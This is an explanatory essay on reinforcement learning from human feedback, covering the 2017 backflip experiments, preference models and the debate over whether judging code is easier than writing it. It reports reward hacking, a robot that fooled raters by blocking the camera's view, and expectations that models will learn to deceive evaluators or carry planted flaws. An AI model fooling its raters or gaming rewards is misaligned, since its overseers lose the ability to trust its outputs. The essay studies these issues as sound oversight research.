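# When reinforcement learning from human feedback works: specifying, judging and the rating of code

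## How human judgements train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its outputs. These people, called raters, score the outputs or say which of two is better. A second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted scores. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and makers of large language models still use it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to problems that are hard to specify, where people often know what they like but cannot put it into a formula.

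Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula for the reward, a number that measures how well a program is doing. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives rewards, and learns by trial and error to favour the actions that bring in more reward. In an arcade game the score can serve as the reward, but household work has no score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how. A rough formula often yields behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted.

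A person can also show a machine what to do and let it imitate. This fails for robots with many joints and non-human shapes, because nobody can demonstrate how they should move. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an imitator struggles to outperform whoever it copies, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

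The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind is the usual starting point for the modern method, though the idea is older. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups who, in 2011, independently inferred an agent's goal from preferences between behaviours. The name RLHF came into use about ten years later. Christiano and colleagues claimed scale as their own contribution. They trained deep neural networks on video games and on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, while the closest earlier work had handled movement with four degrees of freedom and used rewards built from hand-coded features.

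### A backflip from 900 choices

The best-known result is a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg. The researchers wanted it to flip over backwards, land upright and do it again. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, calls the task "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

They had tried to specify it. Two hours of work produced this scoring rule, which the software evaluates at every moment of the robot's movement:

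reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × drive + 0.05 × backslide)

Backroll is the speed at which the body turns backwards, and height is how high the body is. Drive multiplies each motor command by the speed of the joint it moves, and backslide is the speed of backwards travel. A robot trained on this rule does flip, but OpenAI considered its flip much less elegant than the one learned from a rater's choices. The rater made about 900 choices in less than an hour.

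The two hours probably went into tuning the numbers in the rule. The rule's writer has to guess how much height should count relative to rotation, train the robot, watch the result and guess again, and watching the result is already a form of rating. The comparison is informal, though, because OpenAI offered only two animations as evidence, with no measure of elegance. The rater for the backflip was also one of the paper's authors, who knew exactly what sort of flip the team wanted.

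### The loop

Training on a rater's choices runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts in its simulated world, at random to begin with, and the software cuts pairs of clips out of the recording. Each clip lasts one to two seconds.
2. A rater watches the two clips and picks the better one. The rater may also call a tie, which counts half for each clip, or answer "can't tell", after which the software drops the pair.
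3. A neural network, the reward model, trains on all the choices so far. From what happens in a clip it learns to predict how a rater would score it.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects as much predicted reward as possible.
5. The adjusted agent behaves differently, the software cuts new clips from the new behaviour, and the rater compares those.

These steps run side by side, so the agent never waits for the rater. Deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it would cost far too much, so the reward model does the scoring instead. During the backflip training, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Across the experiments, raters judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

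The return to fresh clips in the fifth step was essential. Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering every comparison at the start of training. As the agent's behaviour changed, it moved into situations that the early clips did not cover, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies.

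The researchers also tried to make better use of the rater's time. They trained several reward models, usually three, on different samples of the rater's choices, and the software then showed the rater the pairs on which those models disagreed most. They described this method as crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

### From choices to scores

A rater's choice says only that one clip is better than another, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number. The bridge between them is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It supposes that every output has a score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends on the two scores:

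$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here e is the constant 2.718, and a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over all its moments. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2 to clip A, in which the robot turns halfway over, and a score of 1 to clip B, in which it only hops. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. That chance would be 50 per cent if the scores were equal and 95 per cent if A's score were 3 higher than B's.

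To train the reward model, the software uses the formula in reverse, starting from the recorded choices and searching for scores that would have made them likely. For each choice, it computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model had assigned to that choice. If the rater picks A in the example, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater picks B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the algorithm changes the network more strongly, raising the scores of clips like B relative to clips like A. The paper compares the resulting scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

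Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, stress that comparisons reveal only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to both clips' scores in the formula leaves the predicted chance at 73 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks outputs against each other and has no fixed score at which "good" begins. When a rater compares two failed backflips, one is still rated better unless the rater calls a tie.

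The formula also overestimates how reliable raters are. As the gap in scores grows, the predicted chance of a rater choosing the lower-scoring clip shrinks towards zero, but real people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 73 per cent above to 71 and caps every prediction at 95. This allowance accounts for random errors, which favour no kind of clip, but not for systematic errors, in which raters repeatedly misjudge the same kind of clip and training can exploit the mistake.

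The researchers asked raters to compare clips rather than score them because they found people much more consistent at comparing, especially on the robot tasks. They also tested this choice without human raters, by fitting one reward model to the true total reward of each clip and another to comparisons derived from the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much there. On the games, neither version was consistently better. Clip length also mattered, because raters needed a while to understand what they were looking at. A single frame took almost as long to judge as a short clip and was much less useful for training the reward model.

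### Results on robots and games

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a built-in reward, which was hidden from the agent and used only to measure its performance. In the games, the score on the screen was blacked out so that the agent could not read it. Contractors who did not know the algorithm did most of the rating. They took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of clips, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. For comparison, other runs used a simulated rater, software that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

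On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to the level they reached with the true reward, though training was less stable. People's choices were between half as useful as the simulated rater's and equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues explain that the learned reward gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, and so guides the agent sooner. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, they allow that technical settings may also account for the difference. On one task, a walking robot called the Ant, human raters clearly beat the simulated one. They had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance for a robot that could not yet walk.

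With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents generally did about as well as with the same number of simulated comparisons, or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40 per cent fewer simulated ones. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, agents trained on only 3,300 simulated comparisons equalled or came close to those trained on the score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on simulated comparisons improved a good deal but never matched those trained on the score. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons outperformed one trained on the score with a comparable algorithm. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes a car and so seldom earns a point, but the human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

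Qbert is the clear failure. The player hops from block to block, changing their colours while avoiding enemies and the edge. With the simulated rater, the agent learned slowly but ended up performing nearly as well as one trained on the score. With human raters, it never got past the first level. This contrast suggests that the human judgements were the problem, since the agent could learn the game from correct comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing to evaluate. This is only a plausible guess, because they ran each experiment with human raters only once and name other possible causes for the weaker results with human raters on the games, such as contractors who disagreed with each other or worked at uneven rates.

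All these measurements come from tasks that already had a reward and so did not strictly need raters. The paper also describes three tasks without one, the backflip and two others. A two-legged robot, the Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons in under an hour. An agent in Enduro learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The evidence for these results is videos, and the authors did the rating themselves. The results show that the loop can teach a goal that exists only in somebody's head, but not how often a hired rater would manage the same.

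Human feedback cost little even in 2017. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

The announcement describes another failure that is not in the paper. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to raters to be grasping it. The clips in Qbert probably left raters unsure, but here a clear picture misled them, and every approving choice trained the agent further in the wrong direction. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the display, which let raters estimate depth. It concluded more generally that the algorithm performs only as well as the rater's intuition about what looks correct.

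### Specifying and judging

These cases differ in whether people can specify the task and whether they can judge the output, two abilities that are easy to confuse. Specifying a task means stating in advance what one wants, precisely enough to train on, as either a scoring rule or a finished example. Judging means telling, once an output exists, whether it is good or which of two outputs is better. A task may allow both, one or neither.

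| | People can judge the output | People cannot judge the output |
|---|---|---|
| **People can specify the task** | Winning at Pong | A program that finds the factors of very large numbers |
| **People cannot specify the task** | A graceful backflip | A large program that must withstand attacks nobody has yet devised |

The goal in Pong can be both specified and judged, because the score is a complete specification and anyone can see who is winning. The contractors were told that knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle is good and letting it past the player's own is bad, which amounts to a scoring rule in words. When software can apply such a rule directly, raters add expense and mistakes. They can still help by rewarding partial progress that the official score ignores, as they did in Enduro.

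RLHF is meant for tasks like the backflip. One aim of Christiano and colleagues was to solve tasks "for which we can only *recognize* the desired behavior". The backflip is a borderline case, since two hours of work did produce a rule that made the robot flip. But the rule didn't distinguish a graceful flip from a clumsy one, which a viewer can do in a second or two.

The factoring program is the opposite case. Given a number several hundred digits long, it returns two smaller ones, and a rule can check the answer at once by multiplying them and comparing the product with the original. A person learns nothing from looking at the digits, and may not be able to tell whether the program works even by reading it. Someone could do the multiplication on a computer, but they would then be applying the rule, and their judgement would add nothing. Qbert was probably a similar case when raters saw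 clips under two seconds long, because they could not follow the play but the game still kept a usable score. For tasks like these, using human judgements instead of a rule discards information.

The last combination is the most awkward because nobody can write a rule that covers attacks no one has thought of, and a reader who finds no weakness in a large program has not shown that there is none. Raters will still give preferences if asked, but a model trained on those preferences will learn to write whatever raters take for secure code, and nothing in the training process measures how far that is from code that is actually secure.

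A task's place in the table also depends on who the rater is and what they can see. Raters could not judge from one camera angle whether an object had been grasped, but judging became easy once the white lines were added. Expertise and time matter too. An expert with an afternoon may easily judge a pair that a contractor cannot judge in four seconds.

### From clips to text and code

With a language model, raters compare pairs of answers instead of pairs of clips. The rater sees a prompt (the user's question or request) and two of the model's answers, and picks the better one. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and invites the reader to say which is better, a choice with no right answer. Liu and colleagues use a pair from a public collection in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the rater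 preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The first choice depends on taste and the second on knowledge, but both are recorded in the same way. A rater who had not known who held the office could only have judged the answers by their tone.

The 2017 agent started from random movements, but a language model has already learned to write from a large body of text, and developers usually train it further on examples of good answers before raters compare its outputs. The reward model is commonly a language model too, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It scores an answer as a whole, whereas the 2017 version added up rewards moment by moment. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, by Lambert's count.

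Developers also hold the model back during the final stage. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, slightly simplified, training looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\text{average of } r(x, y) \;-\; \tau \times D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, averaged over many prompts and answers. D measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model, π_ref, and τ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model reproduces the raters' judgements imperfectly. Without the penalty, training tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The penalty limits how far the model can drift, but it applies to useful changes as well as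 harmful ones.

The case for comparing answers is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert makes this claim, as do Liu and colleagues, but it is open to dispute, and it is especially hard to defend for code. A rater who compares two programs reads a request and two pieces of source code, perhaps with a sample of what each prints when it runs. Correct code does what the request asked on every input it may receive, including inputs that nobody tried. A rater can see the whole of a backflip on screen, but can't watch a program run on all its possible inputs.

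Programmers deal with this partly through unit tests, which are small automatic checks that run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. For example, a program meant to return the median of a list of numbers might sort the list and return the middle item. It passes a test on the list 3, 1, 2, because it returns the correct answer, 2. But on 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5, the average of the two middle items, so it fails that test. Tests that used only lists of odd length would have missed this error, and so might a rater who worked through a single example in their head.

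Tests are a form of specification, since a person can write them before any program exists. They specify behaviour only on the inputs they contain, so passing them all is evidence that the code is correct, but not proof. Software can run tests without a rater, so they can also supply the training score directly. Such a score is called a verifiable reward, and Lambert describes training on it as a newer method now used alongside RLHF to build language models.

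When people rate code by choosing between two programs, they judge only which is better. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in such data is often not correct and may just be the less bad of the two. If both programs mishandle lists of even length and one has tidier comments, a rater who misses the fault will probably choose the tidier one, and the reward model will learn to favour tidy comments.

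## Arguments over whether judging is easier than producing

RLHF depends on people judging work that they could not have specified and often could not have produced. Its supporters usually defend this on the principle that evaluating work is easier than making it. Jan Leike, who wrote the 2017 backflip paper with Paul Christiano and others, defended the principle at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He was then at OpenAI and wanted AI systems to take over much of the research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, while people concentrated on checking the results. If the principle holds, raters can keep training a model that has become as good at the task as they are; otherwise, their ratings become unreliable around that point or sooner.

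John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the principle fails for most things people want. People arguing about this in blog posts and comment threads have conflated three questions. Must the judge assess one particular output, or any possible output? May the judge run the code? Was the producer trying to get the work right, or to get it approved?

### Sport, shopping and peer review

Spectators can see who is winning a football match, although very few of them could play in it. Leike argues that any sport worth watching must be like this, since the crowd has to follow the play and the best players have to stand out. Sport is a weak guide to other work because people kept these games partly for being easy to follow, whereas nobody chose the tasks of software engineering for that reason.

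Leike's next example is shopping. Comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, and buyers can also read reviews. He notes that food supplements are an exception, often lacking the ingredients on the label because a buyer would need laboratory equipment to find out. Wentworth thinks most products are more like the supplements. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he looks around his house at the keyboard, the refrigerator and the flip-flops, and expects that research into any of them would usually turn up a fault he had missed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice. A reader answered that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed merits, not faults. Neither had investigated a sample of products, so for now both views rest on personal impressions. Wentworth calls his claim very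 testable but costly to test.

Leike and Wentworth could both be right about refrigerators, because a buyer may find it far easier to judge one than to build one and still bring home a bad one. Wentworth notices this difference, and suspects Christiano believes that checking solutions is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than the usual one that checking a solution is easier than finding it. RLHF needs something close to the stronger claim to be true. Suppose a program takes ten hours to write and two hours to check properly. Checking is much faster than writing, but a rater who has ten minutes will still miss faults, and the reward model learns from that rater's rating.

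Leike estimates that writing a research paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When the conference had separate committees review the same papers, they agreed on 77 per cent of decisions. For papers rated highly enough for a talk, they agreed on acceptance 94 per cent of the time. Leike calls this much higher than the agreement among OpenAI's raters, which he puts at around 70 to 80 per cent, but 77 lies inside that range. Committees would also often agree by chance when most papers are rejected. If each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5 per cent of them (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625).

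So the reviewers detected something in a hundredth of the time the authors had spent. It is less clear what they detected, because two committees that were both swayed by confident prose would also agree. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

Judging whether a scientific idea is true can take centuries. Patel notes in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, a post about training on verifiable rewards, that ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth moves round the Sun because the stars should then appear to shift during the year. The stars do shift, but nobody managed to measure it until 1838. Copernicus's model, published in 1543, also predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the older Earth-centred model, so a reviewer who scored the two on accuracy would have preferred the wrong one.

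### What P and NP establish

Leike also draws on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. A yes-or-no problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means that for an input of length n the number of steps stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), sums up the open question of whether every problem that a computer can verify in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

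A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the roads of a map that visits every town exactly once. Checking a proposed route through 20 towns takes about 40 look-ups, 20 to confirm that each town appears once and 20 to confirm that the roads between them exist. Finding a route by trying every order could mean going through 19!/2 of them, or about 61 million billion. Cleverer methods need far fewer steps, but for all known methods the number of steps in the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of towns. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no polynomial-time method exists for problems like this one, but nobody has proved it.

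Leike concludes that evaluation is formally easier than generation for a large class of problems. Wentworth accepts that P and NP probably differ but objects to the lesson people draw from it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP contains, by definition, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. The theory therefore supports only the claim that where checking is easy, finding a solution is often harder. It gives no reason to think that checking is easy for a new task. Wentworth is right, but his objection weakens the general claim that evaluation is easier than generation more than it weakens Leike's, which covers only a class of problems.

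The analogy also fits confirming a reported bug better than certifying that a program has none. A route can prove that a map has a round trip, but nobody knows of any short evidence that would always prove that a map has none. Similarly, the list 1, 2, 3, 4 proves the fault in the program that returned 3 as its median. But a rater who approves a program accepts that no such list exists, which is more like claiming that a map has no round trip. One of Wentworth's readers makes the same point about checking that a plan contains no hidden message, and assigns the task to co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence.

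Complexity theory doesn't apply to jokes or backflips, because a problem belongs to P or NP only if it can be stated as a computation, with a definite rule for what counts as a solution. A reader of Wentworth's 2024 post says that the hard part of choosing a refrigerator is writing down what makes one best, and that no amount of computing power helps with that. Only experiments can show whether human raters judge such tasks well.

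### One program or any program

Wentworth's counterexample comes from the theory of computation. A program halts if it eventually stops. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and then stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can always tell whether a program will halt. Suppose such a checker, H, existed. A programmer could then build another program, D, that takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H's output predicts, so H is wrong and cannot exist. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to almost every question about what programs compute, including whether a program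 returns the correct median for every list.

The halting problem example is correct, but it doesn't show that checking a given program is harder than writing it. Several of Wentworth's readers noticed that it compares unequal jobs, since the producer writes one program of their choice while the judge must deal with every program anyone could write. The matching job for the producer would be to generate all the programs that halt, which nobody can finish either. If the producer hands over a program that only prints a word, the judge can approve it at a glance, because a program with no loops and no calls to itself always stops.

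Raters, however, are closer to Wentworth's judge than this objection suggests, because they have to assess whatever the model writes. Their job is still narrower than judging every possible program. A language model learns from code by human programmers, who mostly write programs that other people can follow, and such programs rarely resemble D. The difficulty of rating depends on what the model tends to write, and training changes that.

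Whether judging is easier than producing also depends on what the model supplies with its answer. Another reader gives the example of semiprimes, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. A producer can easily make one by multiplying two large primes. A judge who sees only the product may have to factor it, which can be impossible in practice. But if the producer also supplies the two primes, the judge only has to multiply them and check that each is prime, which computers do quickly. For code, the equivalent would be a proof that the program meets the request. Tests and explanations are weaker evidence, and a rater has to judge these as well.

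### With and without running the code

Leike left open whether judging code without running it is easier than writing it. A reviewer has to judge this way when the program might contain a trojan, which is harmful code inside something useful, because running it is dangerous. Leike conceded that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

Running a program makes its visible behaviour much easier to judge. Wei (2025) writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that engineers need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly check whether it works. The layperson checks only the pages they open, however, and learns little about whether a thief could steal the passwords or what happens when a million people log in at once. Wei also lists some data-processing programs among the tasks for which checking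 takes about as long as writing, because a reviewer has to follow every step of somebody else's code.

Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who sends him a large piece of code for an app. He wants to know whether it does what he wants and whether it has security holes. In principle, formal verification can answer both questions, since it proves mathematically that a program meets a specification on every permitted input. But somebody has to write the specification in a formal language. Wentworth gives no measurements, but he thinks that this takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that he often does not understand what he wants well enough to do it at all.

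Sorting a list shows where he is right and where he exaggerates. The specification "the output must be in ascending order" is incomplete, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The writer must add that the output contains exactly the items of the input. The specification is then complete, and it stays two lines long however elaborate the sorting method becomes. For programs like this, with one clear purpose and a complicated method, specifying takes less work than writing. But an app has hundreds of features, and somebody must decide how each should behave in awkward cases. Even the median program needs a decision about lists of even length, and the programmer who overlooked that case in the code could easily overlook it in the specification.

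AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that formal verification went mainstream within a year, and that Anthropic's model Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, a language for proofs that a computer can check, for a single project. Proofs are useful when the producer isn't trusted, because software can check a finished proof however the model arrived at it. Yet Keles is not reassured when he hears that somebody has formally verified a system, because verified systems can still have bugs and people mean many different things by "formal verification". A person still has to judge whether a proof proves the right thing.

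### Sending doubtful work back

A commenter on Wentworth's post on halting defends the view that Wentworth ascribes to Christiano, arguing that a judge does not have to decide every case. Suppose a customer asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. Nobody can say for certain whether it will stop, but the customer can ask for another program. Programmers do the same when they reject a colleague's code because they cannot follow it, even though it may be correct.

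This answers the halting example but leaves the danger of wrong programs that raise no doubt. Imagine that a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are clear and correct, 30 are confusing, and 10 are wrong but look clear. A careful rater sends back the 30 confusing programs and accepts the other 70, including the 10 wrong ones. If training rewards acceptance, confusing programs become rarer, which is useful, but training also rewards both the correct programs and the wrong ones that look correct. Which of these two kinds grows faster depends on which is easier for the model to write.

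Rejecting an output also has to penalize the model, and in RLHF it may not. When a rater in Christiano and colleagues' system answered "can't tell", the software dropped the pair, so an unclear clip lost no score. Comparing two programs has the same weakness if the rater must pick one, because the winner gains score even when the rater would have preferred to reject both.

The reply in the thread is that asking for another attempt works poorly against a producer who is looking for cases that fool the judge. A reviewer who knows the usual mistakes will find many of the faults in honest work, but a saboteur puts faults where the reviewer won't look. Leike accepted this in 2022, noting that even Go programs stronger than any human have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit, and that somebody who controls only the randomness in a model's training can plant a hidden flaw in the model.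 A reviewer who had never heard of this technique would approve the training code.

If raters approve a certain kind of wrong program, training makes that kind more common, even if the model has no wish to deceive. The effect is much like searching for programs that fool the rater. In the same essay, Leike expected that models would at some point learn to fool their human evaluators. Producers in his examples of sport and shopping also want approval, but a phone maker cannot try thousands of variants on the same customer and keep whichever ones sell.

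Defenders of the view that judging is easier than producing have a further reply, which is a good one for code. Secure code is hard to certify because a reviewer has to search all of it for a hole that an attacker could have hidden anywhere, but confirming a hole is usually easy once somebody points to it. The defender who made this reply had looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once it was pointed out. This suggests giving raters a helper that looks for faults, and researchers have since tested AI-written critiques for this purpose. Another reader noted, however, that finding and fixing one fault after another never shows that none remain.

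The two sides also disagreed about what the lack of striking counterexamples proves. The critics argued that people would not notice a flaw too subtle for them to verify, so the lack of known examples is not reassuring. The reply proposed looking for flaws that take an expert an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to find, and settling disputes by running the code, since anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. Code is unusual in allowing this kind of check. Several teams have hidden the results of thorough tests from raters, collected the raters' judgements and then counted the mistakes.

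The critics and defenders also disagreed over how many faults a judge must catch. The critics said reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The defenders answered that a decent chance of catching a fault is enough to make delegating work worthwhile. Whether that is enough for training depends on which faults raters miss. If they catch each kind of fault half the time, every kind still lowers the model's score on average, but if they always miss one kind, their ratings don't discourage it, even if they catch most others. In software under attack, one fault of that kind may be enough to let the attacker in.

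### Wei's conditions

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, used the principle to predict how easily AI can be trained on a task. Under his "verifier's law", that ease is proportional to how easily someone can check the solutions. He lists five conditions for this: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality rather than only passed or failed. The table applies these conditions to three tasks of the kind language models receive.

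| Condition | A joke | A short function, such as the median | A large program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | No, tastes differ | Yes, once the request covers lists of even length | Partly, since users want different things |
| Checking in seconds | Yes, by reading it | Yes, with tests already written | No |
| Many checks at once | Yes, with enough raters | Yes | Only for what the tests cover |
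| Check follows quality | For the taste of the people asked | If the tests include the awkward inputs | Poorly for security and rare inputs |
| Ranking by degree | Yes, by comparison | Roughly, by the share of tests passed | More easily by looks than by correctness |

Jokes do not meet the condition that Wei's idea of verification depends on, but they suit RLHF well. Developers who want jokes that a certain group enjoys can ask that group, because its laughter is the goal. However, the model learns that group's taste rather than a universal standard of humour.

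The function meets all five conditions only because somebody wrote tests for it in advance. As Wei notes, reading code to check that it is correct is tedious, whereas a good set of tests can check any number of solutions quickly. Such tests leave the rater little to judge except style. Without them, the rater has to trace the function by hand, so checking is no longer fast or scalable and loses most of its accuracy. Tests cover only part of a large program, and ratings of the rest may depend on the layout and the parts that the rater happened to try.

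Wei offers his law as a rule of thumb and measures neither ease of training nor verifiability. His main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. He also remarks that it would be hard for a benchmark that didn't meet the first four conditions to become popular. Researchers therefore had few chances to see how models perform on tasks that are hard to check, and the benchmark results cannot show how much worse they would do. The argument about speed is more convincing, because a quick and accurate check lets a model take many training steps and learn a lot from each.

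### Positions in 2026

By January 2026, Leike was leading the alignment science team at Anthropic and was more optimistic than ever. But in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he puts more weight on the limits of judging. His team had spent much of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which are difficult and have no clear test of success. It had made little progress, and he does not know why. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable answers do not benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve. If so, the available test material was at fault, and the lack of progress does not show whether people can judge such tasks.

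Leike also writes that alignment research is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. Once they cannot, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He plans to avoid that situation by building an automated researcher about as good as a human one, whose work human experts could follow. Where judging is hard, he suggests two measures that would replace a judgement of taste with something closer to a specification. Researchers would write a detailed scoring guide and refine it until models can no longer exploit it easily, or have models repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

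A reader replied that this underestimates how much of the work is fuzzy. A model that writes a research program makes dozens of small choices, such as how to structure the code and which results to plot, and nobody can check them all. If copies of one model do all the work, they will also tend to make the same mistakes, with no independent colleague to catch them. Staff at Anthropic took a related precaution in 2026 when choosing a problem for studying automated alignment research. They picked known failures such as deception, which have public benchmarks, over work that is hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement could let a model's errors pass.

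The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts that in 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, warned that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so existing alignment methods would not scale. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak writes that models have arguably passed the level at which reliable and scalable human supervision can keep them safe, and that alignment has still kept improving, although it could have levelled off if RLHF had run "out of steam". He does not claim that the problem is solved, and he warns against waiting for AI to solve it.

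Others dispute that the limit has been passed. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. Help from another model is useful for some long records of a model's work, but he attributes this to the amount of work rather than to any limit on human understanding. Leike's remark about easy mode implies the same. On their view, the progress so far came while people could still check the outputs, so it cannot show what happens when they no longer can. Part of the disagreement may lie in the word "scalable", since a person who can understand any single page a model writes may still have no time to read a million of them.

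The improvement is also hard to judge. The best measure Leike knows, which he calls very imperfect, has one model try to provoke bad behaviour in another while a third scores the result. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal during 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's became more aligned too. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, but Leike's best guess is that this explains only a minor part of the gain at Anthropic. He gives no estimate for the other companies. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* reports that Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. This is compatible with Barak's trend, because models can improve on every available measure while people remain unable to check the work that matters most.

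## What theory says about mistakes in the ratings

Raters make mistakes even on tasks that people judge well, so RLHF can work only if training tolerates some mistakes. Collecting more ratings cancels out random errors but repeats systematic ones. A little algebra shows why random errors mostly increase the number of ratings needed, while systematic errors can push training in the wrong direction.

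### Errors that average out

Suppose an attentive rater prefers program A to program B with probability p, but answers at random in a share e of all comparisons. A random answer picks A half the time, so the share of ratings in favour of A is

$$q = (1-e)\,p + \frac{e}{2}$$

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.1, this gives 0.72 + 0.05, or 0.77. Subtracting ½ from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − e)(p − ½), so careless answers shrink A's lead but never reverse it. The lead disappears only if every answer is random. A developer who knows e can recover p, since (0.77 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.8. Christiano and colleagues built a correction of this kind into their reward model by allowing for random answers.

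When some answers are random, a developer needs more ratings to establish with a given confidence which program raters prefer. The number needed is proportional to q(1 − q)/(q − ½)². In the example, it rises by a little over a third if 10 per cent of answers are random, and becomes between five and six times as large if 50 per cent are.

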